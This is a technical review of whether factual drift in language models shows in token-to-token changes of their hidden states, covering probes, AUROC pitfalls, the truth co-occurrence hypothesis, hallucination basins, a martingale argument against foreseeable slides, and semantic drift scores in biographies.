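# Factual drift in language models and whether it shows in token-to-token changes of their representations

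## Factual drift, token representations and the hypothesis

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, called a token, at a time. Factual drift is a shift in the generated text from true or supported statements to false or unsupported ones, which can be just as fluent. A reader can detect drift by checking the text against the facts. Some researchers have instead looked for it in the model's representations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it writes. One hypothesis is that drift shows in how these vectors change from one token to the next.

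Suppose a model has to write a short biography and produces this:

> Harrison Ford is an American actor who played Han Solo in *Star Wars*. He was born on July 13, 1943.

Everything is true up to the year, which should be 1942. (The example adapts one from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, who planted a false birth date in a biography of Ford to see whether one error leads to others.)

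Models handle text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The onset token is the first token of a false or unsupported span, here the first token of the year. A model whose vocabulary cuts numbers into groups of three digits writes 1943 as "194" and "3". The false span begins at "194", but the true year also begins with "194", so the text first becomes wrong at "3". Onset labels can easily be off by a token, which matters a good deal for a hypothesis about changes from one token to the next.

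*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) defines an older, related term, semantic drift, as a text's divergence from the subject set by the prompt, with a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness. Factual drift covers only the loss of truthfulness. The paper also defines a drift point, the place in a text's list of facts that best divides mostly supported facts from mostly unsupported ones, and reports this correct-then-incorrect order in biographies from several models. The drift point's position is measured in facts, while the onset token's is measured in tokens. A biography that gets one year wrong and then recovers has an onset token but no clear drift point.

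Hallucination, the broader term, means fluent generated content that is either false or not supported by the given source. These two standards can give different results. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a grader who checks a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty only against his Wikipedia page will reject the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because the page doesn't contain it. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, also separates content that contradicts established knowledge, like Ford's year, from content that nobody can verify, like an invented person. Studies of models that answer from a supplied document usually judge an answer by whether the document supports it. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) calls the places where such an answer has to agree with the document on a name, a date or a number "factual decision points". Two studies of "hallucination"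 can therefore label the same sentence differently, and a detector that works for one label may fail for the other.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Given a prompt x, a model assigns a probability to a whole answer y of T tokens by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

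The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one (or takes the most probable), and the process repeats with that token added to the text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) stresses that a prompt is fixed from outside, while the context of an answer increasingly consists of tokens the model generated. Once the biography gives Ford's birth year as 1943, a later sentence may give his age at the release of *Star Wars* as 33, which would be false but consistent with that year.

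Between reading a token and producing the next one, the model passes a vector through a stack of layers. The stack starts from the input embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table by the token's identity. Each layer then computes a new vector for that position from the layer below, drawing on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. The result for token position t at layer l is the hidden state h(t, l). In Llama-7B, a widely studied open model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The last layer's state yields the probabilities for the next token. In the notation of Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, with L for the last layer, the rule is

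$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,h(t, L) + b)$$

where W and b are learned weights and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Many papers use the word "embedding" for hidden states as well as input embeddings. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (2024) writes of "contextualized embedding vectors (also named hidden states)", and *HD-NDEs* (2025), which describes a detector, writes of the embedding from the last layer. The distinction matters because the input embedding of "1943" is the same vector in a false sentence about Ford and in a true sentence about the battle of Kursk (some models add information about position, but none about meaning). The step from the embedding of a comma to the embedding of "1943" is therefore also the same in both sentences, and no detector could use it to tell whether a sentence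 is true. A hypothesis about truth has to concern hidden states after the input layer, which include information from the context.

For the end of the biography, counting positions from "13" and treating the year as one token, a model with 32 layers fills in this grid:

| Layer | "13" | "," | "1943" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (last) | h(1, 32) | h(2, 32) | h(3, 32) |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1 | h(1, 1) | h(2, 1) | h(3, 1) |
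| 0 (input embedding) | h(1, 0) | h(2, 0) | h(3, 0) |

A token transition, or horizontal step, is the change in representation from one token to the next at the same layer, h(t+1, l) − h(t, l). A layer transition, or vertical step, is the change from one layer to the next for the same token, h(t, l+1) − h(t, l). Here h(t, l) is the representation of token t at layer l.

Authors use "drift", "trajectory" and "dynamics" both for changes across layers and for changes from token to token, but a result about one is not evidence about the other. The "Drift Score" of *D²HScore* (2025) is an average distance between adjacent layers, and the "representational drift" in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) is also a change across layers, at the position of the answer. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*,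 measure both, calling the change across layers "inter-layer degradation" and the change across tokens "temporal drift". Cherukuri and Varshney define a trajectory through the layers and note that a whole generation is also a trajectory of final states, but they mostly analyse the former.

### What a token transition contains

The model computes h(2, l), the column of the comma, before anything has settled the year. Only when the last state in that column has produced its probabilities does the sampling procedure draw "1942" or "1943". Imagine two runs that share every token up to the comma and then draw different years. Their states at the comma are identical at every layer. Subtracting the true run's transition from the false run's gives

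$$[h_F(3,l) - h(2,l)] - [h_T(3,l) - h(2,l)] = h_F(3,l) - h_T(3,l)$$

Both transitions start from the same earlier state, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In this matched comparison, the transition therefore separates the false year from the true one exactly as well as the single state at the year does. At layer 0, the remainder is the difference between two entries in the lookup table. At higher layers, it mixes what the network has computed from "1943" in the context of a biography of Ford with the fact that the token is "1943" and not "1942". Every token transition contains the identity of the newly drawn token in this way, so a detector that uses transitions is partly responding to which token was drawn.

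Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, illustrates the point with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. He sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts and kept the 27 prompts that gave at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. Before the first token was sampled, the two groups necessarily had identical states. Their output distributions diverged at the next step in 23 of the 25 prompts he analysed, and Akarlar concludes that "No prompt exhibits gradual drift". That conclusion needs some care because the runs already contain different words by that step, and two correct completions with different wording would diverge there too. The sudden split shows where the texts diverged, but doesn't show that falsehood caused the split.

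The state before the draw cannot contain the draw's outcome, but it may still indicate the risk of hallucination. In the same experiment, it predicted how often a prompt would lead to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.78 at layer 15.

Papers also number their states differently. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) pairs each token with the state available before the model generates that token, which is one column to the left in the grid above. "The transition at the onset" can therefore mean either the step into the onset token, which includes the false word, or the step before it. The earlier step is complete before the model generates the year, so only that step could support a forecast.

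### Probes and AUROC

To test whether hidden states carry a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label such as true or false from a hidden state. The hidden states come from two kinds of text. Live generation is text that the model under study produced and someone labelled afterwards. Teacher-forced text comes from another source, and the model only processes it as input.

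Many probes read only the final token's state. To show how this can fail, *HD-NDEs* gives models the same question with a right and a wrong answer that end in the same few words, and reduces each token's state to one number. The numbers differ in the middle of the answers but nearly coincide at the end, so a probe of the final state might miss the error. However, each state contains thousands of numbers, so the final states could still differ in ways that a single number doesn't show. Failures of this kind are a main reason for reading the whole sequence of states.

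The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC can make a detector of onset tokens look more useful than it is, because onsets are rare. If a text of 300 tokens has one onset, a threshold that catches 80% of onsets and wrongly flags 10% of other tokens will raise about 30 false alarms and catch at most one onset.

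### The hypothesis in three strengths

The hypothesis seems to have no single founding paper. The earliest explicit version may be in *PoLLMgraph* (2024), where Zhu, Chen and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are "likely driven by the model's internal state transitions" and model the sequence of states from token to token. *HD-NDEs* treats that sequence as points on a continuous path. An informal variant appears on a George Washington University research blog, whose author tracked how close "transition vectors" came to the word "True" over the course of an answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a theoretical version, in which small deviations can pass from token to token because no strong force pulls the model back. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) predicts smooth paths for factual content and oscillating ones for hallucinated content,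 but its paths run through the model's layers rather than from token to token.

A text can drift from the facts without a matching drift inside the model. When Zhao and colleagues planted the false birth date in GPT-4o's biographies, the precision of the following sentences hardly changed (91.2% of their facts had support, against 90.8% without the planted error). Longer biographies did contain a larger share of errors, which Zhao and colleagues attributed mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. If so, a text can get worse because its later facts are harder, without any departure that builds up from step to step.

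The versions bundle together claims of very different strength:

1. The state claim: hidden states carry information about whether the text has left the truth.
2. The onset claim: the token transition at the onset differs from other token transitions.
3. The added-information claim: the transition tells a detector something that the states, the output probabilities and the words do not.

A probe would support the state claim if it read only single states and separated true from false text on topics and phrasings absent from its training. Refuting the claim is harder, because a failed probe may only mean that the information is in a form a small classifier cannot read. The failure would have to repeat across layers, kinds of probe and models. The choice of model alone can change the result. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports five internal measurements that were all at chance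 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but showed an effect in one with 1.6 billion. The paper attributes this to a threshold of scale, though the two models also come from different families. Even if the state claim is true, transitions would still need to be tested separately.

The onset claim depends on what counts as "other transitions". Onset tokens tend to be names, dates and numbers, while much of any text is function words such as "the", "of" and "was". *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tracked an internal signal in three models. The signal, which is not itself a token transition, was high at factual tokens in general and near zero at function words, and abnormal spikes were more frequent at hallucinated tokens. A study that compares onsets with all other tokens could therefore detect only that a token is a number, not that it is false. Ford's false year should be compared with a correct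 year in the same kind of sentence.

Yu and colleagues studied vision-language models, which describe images, and compared hallucinated object words with correct words of the same kind. The hallucinated words showed larger changes from step to step, mostly in middle and late layers. Their measure captures only the size of a change, so it would miss a false token whose change is as large as a true token's but in a different direction.

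The results also depend on which false tokens a study counts. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found the first token of a hallucinated span far easier to detect than the later ones. Pooling the whole span would therefore dilute an effect at the onset. The onset claim would fail if the transition at the onset did not differ in length or direction, at any layer, from correct transitions matched for token kind and position.

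The added-information claim needs to be narrowed before anyone can test it. A token transition is the difference of two states, so it cannot contain information that the two states together lack. A linear probe on the pair can reproduce any linear probe on the difference, since w·(h(t+1, l) − h(t, l)) equals w·h(t+1, l) − w·h(t, l). The claim can mean that the transition contains information that the current state alone lacks, or that subtraction makes the information easier to learn from few examples.

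*Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) comes close to the former reading. Its detector joins the current token's state to the previous token's at one layer, and including the previous token consistently helped. But the states come from a reviewing model that reads teacher-forced text from another system, so the gain may reflect local wording rather than anything in the model that made the error. Order can help without access to the generating model. The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses differences between successive tokens and sentences, all computed from the text and outside models.

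Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, names two of the right comparisons, which are whether transitions improve detection beyond output uncertainty and whether they beat the best single layer. His detector mixes layer transitions, a fused state and a step-to-step difference, so its reported 9.4-point lead over a single-layer probe cannot be attributed specifically to token transitions. A clean test would compare two detectors of equal size during live generation. Both would receive the current state, the output probabilities and the identities of the current and previous tokens, but only one would receive the transition. If that detector kept an advantage on unseen topics, the result would support the claim that factual drift shows in token-to-token changes. If the advantage disappeared once the other detector received the previous token's identity, the transition would have provided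 only information already available from the text.

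## Theoretical reasons for and against a signal in transitions

Language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, and nobody labels that text as true or false. Any theory behind the hypothesis therefore has to explain why a model would track truth at all.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that in natural text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopedia to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can put more probability on the second and so predict the page better.

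They checked this premise on MAVEN-FACT, a set of 2,913 news articles whose annotators marked whether the text presents each event as having happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, both were certain-false, roughly twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This result supports the premise less than it seems to, because the labels apply to events rather than statements. For example, an accurate report that a strike did not take place contains a certain-false event but no false statement.

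### What a model gains by inferring truth

To isolate the incentive, Ravfogel and colleagues created a small synthetic dataset in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the list of attributes. A single hidden variable, truthful or untruthful, therefore determines how both attributes are chosen.

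A model that has memorised the capitals but ignores the hidden variable has to give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ every time. A model that infers the variable from "France Paris" can be almost certain of "Tokyo", and after "France Rome" it can spread its probability evenly over the list. When the list is long, the average saving on that prediction, in bits, is

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

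At ρ = 0.5 the saving is one bit. In truthful texts the probability of the right attribute doubles from 0.5 to 1, and in untruthful texts the probability of whichever random attribute comes next also doubles. At ρ = 0.99 the saving is only 0.08 bits, so a model gains much less when nearly all the texts are truthful.

The first attribute reveals the hidden variable almost completely. With 20 attributes and ρ = 0.8, a correct first attribute raises the probability that the text is truthful from 0.8 to about 0.99 (a random draw is occasionally correct), while a wrong one lowers it to 0. If hidden states encode this probability, they should change abruptly around the first false attribute, which favours the onset claim. But no text in this world starts truthful and becomes untruthful. A model trained there would learn that the first error means the text was unreliable from the start, which differs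 from detecting factual drift.

### How a toy transformer forms a truth direction

The theoretical model has one layer. Its attention gives equal weight to every token so far, and a simplified layer normalisation then rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. Each token has its own input axis, and each possible prediction has its own output axis. After training, the tokens contribute to the state in a regular pattern (all strengths are set to 1 here for simplicity):

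- "France" adds +1 on the output axis for Paris and −1 on the input axis for France.
- "Paris" adds −1 on the output axis for Paris and +1 on the input axis for France.

In a true pair, these contributions cancel. But "Rome" adds −1 on the output axis for Rome and +1 on the input axis for Italy, so the pair "France Rome" leaves four entries uncancelled. The state is therefore longer for a false pair than for a true one.

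Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation step, no linear probe at the attribute could separate true from false pairs in this model, even though their states differ in length. The state at the attribute also contains the token's own embedding and a position marker, each of size 1. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves the four entries left over in the false case. The squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × (1/2)² = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length leaves the position marker at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in the true case and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in the false case. Before this step the marker was the same in every text, but now a linear probe can separate the two cases using that coordinate alone.

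After a true pair, the rescaling also makes the remaining entries larger, so the model is more confident when it predicts the second attribute. After the false pair in "France Rome Japan", Paris and Tokyo tie for the highest score.

The theoretical model fixes where attention goes. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of a one-layer network, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, the truth signal was much stronger at the second subject than at the first attribute. "Japan" can attend to both "France" and "Rome", so the state at "Rome" need not carry the signal. In four of five runs with three layers, however, the signal formed at the attribute, and the network then copied it forward. A detector that reads only the step into the false word could therefore miss a signal that appears one token later.

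The one-layer network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but the truth direction emerged only after about 7,500, or roughly a million examples. Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on English sentences from CounterFact (a collection of simple facts with false alternatives), also memorised the facts first and developed a truth direction later. Each of these transformers learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that one truth direction would work for many kinds.

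### Tests in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B, an open model trained on ordinary text. It completed a CounterFact sentence about which language a person speaks, after reading either false sentences or the same number of true ones. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

They also tried to reverse the effect. A linear classifier could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. At layer 11, they took the average state for true sentences, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times the result to every state. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences.

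Both results fit the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, but the first has a simpler explanation. Each false sentence pairs a person with the wrong language, so a model that merely continued the pattern of mismatches would also become less likely to give the right language. In the toy world, "truth" means only the attribute that the training data most often pair with a subject, so a popular misconception would count as true.

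The details of the toy mechanism may not apply to real language models either. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, a probe for whether the preceding statements were true improved from an AUROC of 0.38 at the start of training to 0.83 at the end. But the separation built up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created it. They present the toy model as one possible mechanism.

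The Llama result also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a false birth date planted in GPT-4o's biographies hardly lowered the precision of later sentences. One possible reason is that two false sentences on their own suggest an unreliable source, while one wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography looks like a slip.

### Deviations that nothing corrects

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis concerns what a model learns, whereas *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* describes how a model generates text. The model's stored results for the tokens so far form a state, and that state and the next token exactly determine the following state. The only randomness comes from sampling each token.

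A language model may sample an improbable token that makes a claim false but still reads well. Every later prediction then depends on text that contains the error. According to the paper, the network is roughly neutral towards such deviations, neither pulling the state back towards a factual path nor quickly amplifying the error. The deviation persists, and the text can continue coherently but falsely.

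A one-number model makes the consequences for transitions clearer (it is an illustration, not part of the paper). Let the first wrong token cause a deviation of size 1, and let each further token multiply that deviation by a constant a:

| a | Deviation at successive tokens | Change from token to token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (corrected) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 |
| 1 (neutral) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
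| 1.5 (amplified) | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 | +0.5, +0.75, +1.125 |

In the neutral case, every state after the error differs from what it would have been, but only the transition into the error shows the deviation. So if the paper is right about neutrality, a detector should look for a lasting shift in the states after a single jump, because a method that looks for continuing movement will find nothing.

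The argument for neutrality is weak. The paper offers no experiment and appeals to interpretability results without citing a particular study. Those results concern how a disturbance passes from layer to layer, while the conclusion concerns how an error passes from token to token. An error may also persist simply because the false word stays in the context, where attention can return to it. That would happen even if each new hidden state itself carried little trace of the error.

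### Hallucination basins

Cherukuri and Varshney propose that something pulls the model's state in the wrong direction. They borrow the idea of a basin of attraction from dynamical systems theory, which is a region from which every path leads towards the same place, as water in a valley runs to the lowest point.

Their definition starts with a reference state μ(l) for each layer l. This is the average hidden state over about 1,000 uninformative inputs, such as an empty string or the single word "Hello". The basin at layer l is a ball around that reference state:

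$$B_l(r) = \{h : \lVert h-\mu(l)\rVert \le r\}$$

For the ball to count as a hallucination basin, states that enter it must also stay inside it at later layers, and states inside it must produce the same output whatever the prompt was. On this account, a model hallucinates when its state has collapsed towards a default and lost the information specific to the question.

The main theorem concerns a block of layers that contract, which means that each layer f(l) brings states closer to the reference by at least a fixed factor α below 1:

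$$\lVert f_l(h)-\mu(l+1)\rVert \le \alpha\,\lVert h-\mu(l)\rVert$$

A state that enters the ball then stays inside, and after k more layers it is at most α^k r from the reference. With α = 0.9, the maximum distance after ten layers is about 35% of r.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption that layers contract, so its relevance depends on whether real layers do. According to a separate proof, they do when attention is spread nearly evenly over the context. In that case, α equals a normalisation factor, assumed to be below 1, times one plus the combined stretching by attention and the feed-forward network. Contraction requires α to be below 1, so if normalisation shrinks differences by 10%, attention and the feed-forward network together must add less than about 11%. A suitable choice of radius is supposed to ensure this, but a smaller ball doesn't necessarily reduce the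 stretching.

The basins also describe how representations change across layers, not across tokens. Each new token's column starts from its own input embedding, and the trapping theorem does not imply that it will be trapped if the previous column was.

Cherukuri and Varshney expect basins to depend on the task. Questions with a single right answer should give a sharp basin, while summaries, which have countless acceptable versions, should not. Common misconceptions should give several basins that overlap with true answers, because the model retrieves a false memory as confidently as a true one. They tested this by asking whether a final-token state lay closer to the average factual state or to the average hallucinated one. The AUROCs, each from the layer with the best result, were:

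| Dataset and task | Four models with 1–3 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, multi-step questions | 0.91–1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FEVER, claims to verify | 0.52–0.73 | not tested | not tested |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.51–0.68 | not tested | not tested |

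The smaller models mostly follow the expected order. The two larger ones reverse it, with misconceptions far easier to separate than plain questions, although these tests used only 1,000 examples per dataset. The measurements also fit poorly with a theorem that sets a lower bound on the ratio of the spread of factual states to that of hallucinated ones. This bound rises with the number of valid answers, and summaries usually have more of those than questions do. Yet the measured ratio in the smallest Llama model was 4.55 for HaluEval questions and only 1.45 for summaries.

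The perfect scores on MuSiQue should be interpreted cautiously. Three models reached 1.00 at layer 1 or layer 3, after very little processing, which suggests that the true and false examples differ superficially, for example in length or wording. The paper describes its states as coming from the models' own decoding, but its templates for both question datasets insert a supplied answer. The test also measures distance to the average hallucinated state, whereas the paper defines the basin around the average uninformative state, and two classes can have different averages without either collapsing to a default.

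The causal experiment pushed factual states towards the hallucinated average during generation. This raised the estimated probability of hallucination more than pushes in a random or orthogonal direction did. However, that probability came from a classifier trained on hidden states, and moving a state towards one class will usually raise such a classifier's score for that class. The experiment also used only five prompts. Checking the generated answers against the facts on many prompts would be a much stronger test.

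Akarlar's attractor account does concern generation from token to token. He copied internal activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. Copying from a hallucinated run into a correct one spoiled the answer in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer, while the reverse repaired it in 33.3%. Random activations had an effect in 12.5%. Hallucination was easier to enter than to leave, as expected if it is an attractor basin, but a question also has many wrong answers and few right ones, which could produce some of the same asymmetry. Since a single intervention repaired the answer in a third of trials, hallucination is also easier to escape than the theorem about layers implies.

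### Derivation: what subtraction can add

Whatever theory is right, two constraints follow from definitions and elementary probability. They are derivations, not experimental findings.

The first reason is that subtracting one state from the next adds no linear information to the pair. As explained in the discussion of the added-information claim, a linear probe on the transition is a linear probe on both states, with the weights for one the negative of the weights for the other.

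Using only the difference can still help when data are limited, because in Llama-7B a probe on the difference has 4,096 weights to learn, while a probe on the pair has 8,192. Subtraction can also remove a misleading clue. Suppose most of the false training texts happen to be about medicine and most of the true ones about sport. A probe on the pair might learn to recognise medicine, and would then fail on false texts about sport. If the topic contributes the same amount to both states, subtraction cancels it, though how much this helps in practice needs to be tested.

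Subtraction also removes useful information. Suppose a truth coordinate is +1 in true text and −1 in false text, and its values over four tokens are +1, +1, −1, −1. The differences are 0, −2 and 0. The −2 marks the start of the false text, but the difference between the two false tokens is 0, the same as between the two true ones. A detector given only the last difference couldn't tell that the text was false.

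The result applies only to linear probes. The length of a transition, for instance, isn't a linear function of the two states, so a detector that uses length can outperform a linear probe on both states. A flexible enough non-linear detector could compute the length from the two states.

### Derivation: why a calibrated probability has no foreseeable slide

The second constraint concerns forecasts. Let q(t) be the probability that the finished text will be correct, given its first t tokens. Suppose a probe reports exactly this number, so that it is calibrated for every prefix, and suppose the model draws each next token v from its own distribution. Averaging over the possible draws gives

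$$\mathbb{E}[q(t+1)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t] = \sum_v p(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)\,P(\text{correct}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t,v) = q(t)$$

The last step is the law of total probability. The expected change is zero, a property that makes q(t) what mathematicians call a martingale.

Suppose a text has probability q = 0.7 of ending correct, and the next token will determine whether it does. With probability 0.7 the model draws the right token and q rises to 1, a change of +0.3. With probability 0.3 it draws the wrong one and q falls to 0, a change of −0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

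Suppose a biography will make 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, and counts as correct only if all of them are. At the start, the probability q that it will be correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. A true first claim raises q to 0.68, and a false one lowers it to 0. Until an error occurs, q rises slightly with each true claim. Nothing in the prefix predicts a fall in q, because any such evidence would already have lowered it.

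The derivation rules out a slide that someone reading the prefix could predict. Zero expected change would, on its own, still allow many small, unpredictable movements. The jumps arise because a few tokens, such as names and dates, settle most factual questions.

A slide can nevertheless appear in hindsight. If a researcher keeps only the texts that ended up wrong, the expected change at each step becomes

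$$\mathbb{E}[q(t+1)-q(t)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t,\ \text{ends wrong}] = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}[q(t+1)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t]}{1-q(t)}$$

This is negative whenever the next token carries any information about the outcome. In the example above, the variance is 0.21, and dividing it by 0.3 gives the drop of 0.7. If a researcher collects only false texts, their average curve may therefore decline before the error only because of how the texts were chosen. A fair test of early warning has to include texts that looked equally risky but turned out correct.

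The result also depends on what the probe predicts. The chance that the next claim is true can fall predictably as a biography moves from famous facts to obscure ones. The expected value of q can still stay constant, because q reflected the harder claims from the beginning.

The assumptions can fail in several ways:

- The sampling may differ from the distribution for which the probe is calibrated. A lower temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens more likely still, would change odds of 0.7 to 0.3 into about 0.84 to 0.16. A probe calibrated for the original odds would then rise by 0.14 on average. Text from another author breaks the assumption too, as do a user's messages in a conversation, over which representations may also change.
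- The probe may miss information. A probe that reads one hidden state can be right on average for all texts with similar states and still be wrong for a particular prefix. Its later corrections would then be predictable to someone who had read the whole prefix.
- The model may always take the most probable token. The prefix then determines the rest of the text, so the ideal q is already 0 or 1 and never moves. A real probe might still change its estimate as the text unfolds, because it hasn't worked out the continuation in advance.
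- The probe's raw score may not be a probability. Many linear probes produce log-odds, and if q moves from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.2 with an expected change of zero, the log-odds rise by 0.33 on average.

The derivation constrains only a calibrated probability. The hidden state can move steadily for many reasons, including grammar and token position, so it may slide predictably along a proposed truth direction. But its value along that direction can't then be a calibrated probability of ending correct unless one of the assumptions has failed.

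### A small signal among changes of word

Even a real jump may be hard to detect, because every token transition also reflects a change of word. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, one for truth and one for the identity of the current word. An ordinary step moves the state by (0, 6), while a step into a false word moves it by (−1, 6).

The lengths of these steps are 6 and √37, or about 6.08. If ordinary steps vary in length between 4 and 8, a detector based on length can't pick out the extra 0.08. A probe that reads exactly along the truth axis would separate the two steps perfectly, giving 0 for the ordinary step and −1 for the false one. But if its direction is off by 10 degrees and picks up a little of the word axis, the ordinary step gives 6 × sin 10°, or +1.04, and the false step gives +0.06. Another ordinary step, with a word change of (0, −6), gives −1.04, so it looks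 much more like an error than the false step does.

Whether subtraction helps depends on the kind of noise. Let the shift at an error be 1 and persist afterwards. Let each token add independent, normally distributed word noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the probe's reading. Some texts may also have a constant offset from their topic. The AUROCs for separating false from true would be:

| What the detector reads | No topic offset | Topic offset with standard deviation 5 |
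|---|---|---|
| The current state | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| The token transition | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean of 16 states after the onset minus mean of 16 before | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A transition contains the word noise of two tokens, so it does worse than a single state when there is no topic offset. It does better only when the offset varies more than the word noise. Averaging over 16 tokens on each side works best in this example, but the shift must last, and the result is available only 16 tokens into the false passage.

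In real text, the same pair of consecutive words tends to produce similar movements in the representation, so these movements aren't independent noise. A detector that also receives both words could learn to subtract part of the movement and find a smaller signal in what remains.

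## What individual tokens reveal

The hypothesis assumes that texts often start out true and then go wrong. Spataru and colleagues tested this on biographies with their semantic drift score. Their pipeline splits a biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against Wikipedia. It then cuts the list of facts at every possible point k and calculates

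$$SD(k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{supported share before the cut} + \text{unsupported share after it})$$

The highest value is the text's score, and the cut that produces it is the drift point. A parameter m sets the minimum number of facts on each side of the cut.

Take ten facts, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, in the order 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Four of the possible cuts give:

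| Cut after fact | Supported before | Unsupported after | SD(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |

No other cut scores above 0.86, so the drift point comes after the third fact. A text scores 1 if all its true facts come before its false ones.

### How often texts go from correct to incorrect

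Llama-2-70B, an open model, wrote 500 biographies with an average score of 0.78. GPT-4 also scored 0.78. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 scored almost the same, 0.76, even though only 35% of its facts had support, compared with 45% for the 70B model.

Those scores are less impressive than they look. Spataru and colleagues expect a text with no clear order to score about 0.5, but each score is the best of many cuts, and one of them can score well by chance. Suppose m is 1 and a biography opens with a true fact. The cut after that fact scores the average of 1 and the unsupported share of the remaining facts. About 55% of Llama-2-70B's facts lacked support, so this cut scores about 0.78, whatever their order. A larger m weakens the effect, though the paper reports that changing m made little difference to the scores.

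A permutation test gives better evidence. It estimates the probability that a random shuffle of the same facts would score as high as the real order. That probability averaged below 0.02 for the paragraphs that Spataru and colleagues classed as drifting. They found a significantly high score in more than 40% of paragraphs. So the correct-then-incorrect order is real, but a large share of the biographies doesn't clearly show it.

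Drift often started early. Fewer than 7% of the paragraphs had ten or more correct facts before the first wrong one, and in 37% the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts. Some of this may again be chance, since a short segment at either end of a list can easily be all true or all false. But an early drift point would be a problem for any detector that compares states before and after an error, because there would be little true text before the error.

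The examples also vary. In one biography, a single correct fact about a rugby player is followed by an invented career. Another, about the Queen of Thailand, repeats short sentences that each give her a new former occupation. A detector of token transitions might respond to the second biography simply because of this repetition.

Newer models have the same tendency in a milder form. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the facts had support at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that when models summarize a long document, content that the document doesn't support tends to appear near the end of the summary.

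### Whether one error leads to the next

A late concentration of errors could mean that each error makes the next more likely, or that the later facts are harder. Zhao and colleagues favour the second explanation. They scored each fact 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported, then measured how strongly each score correlated with the ones after it. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero at greater distances.

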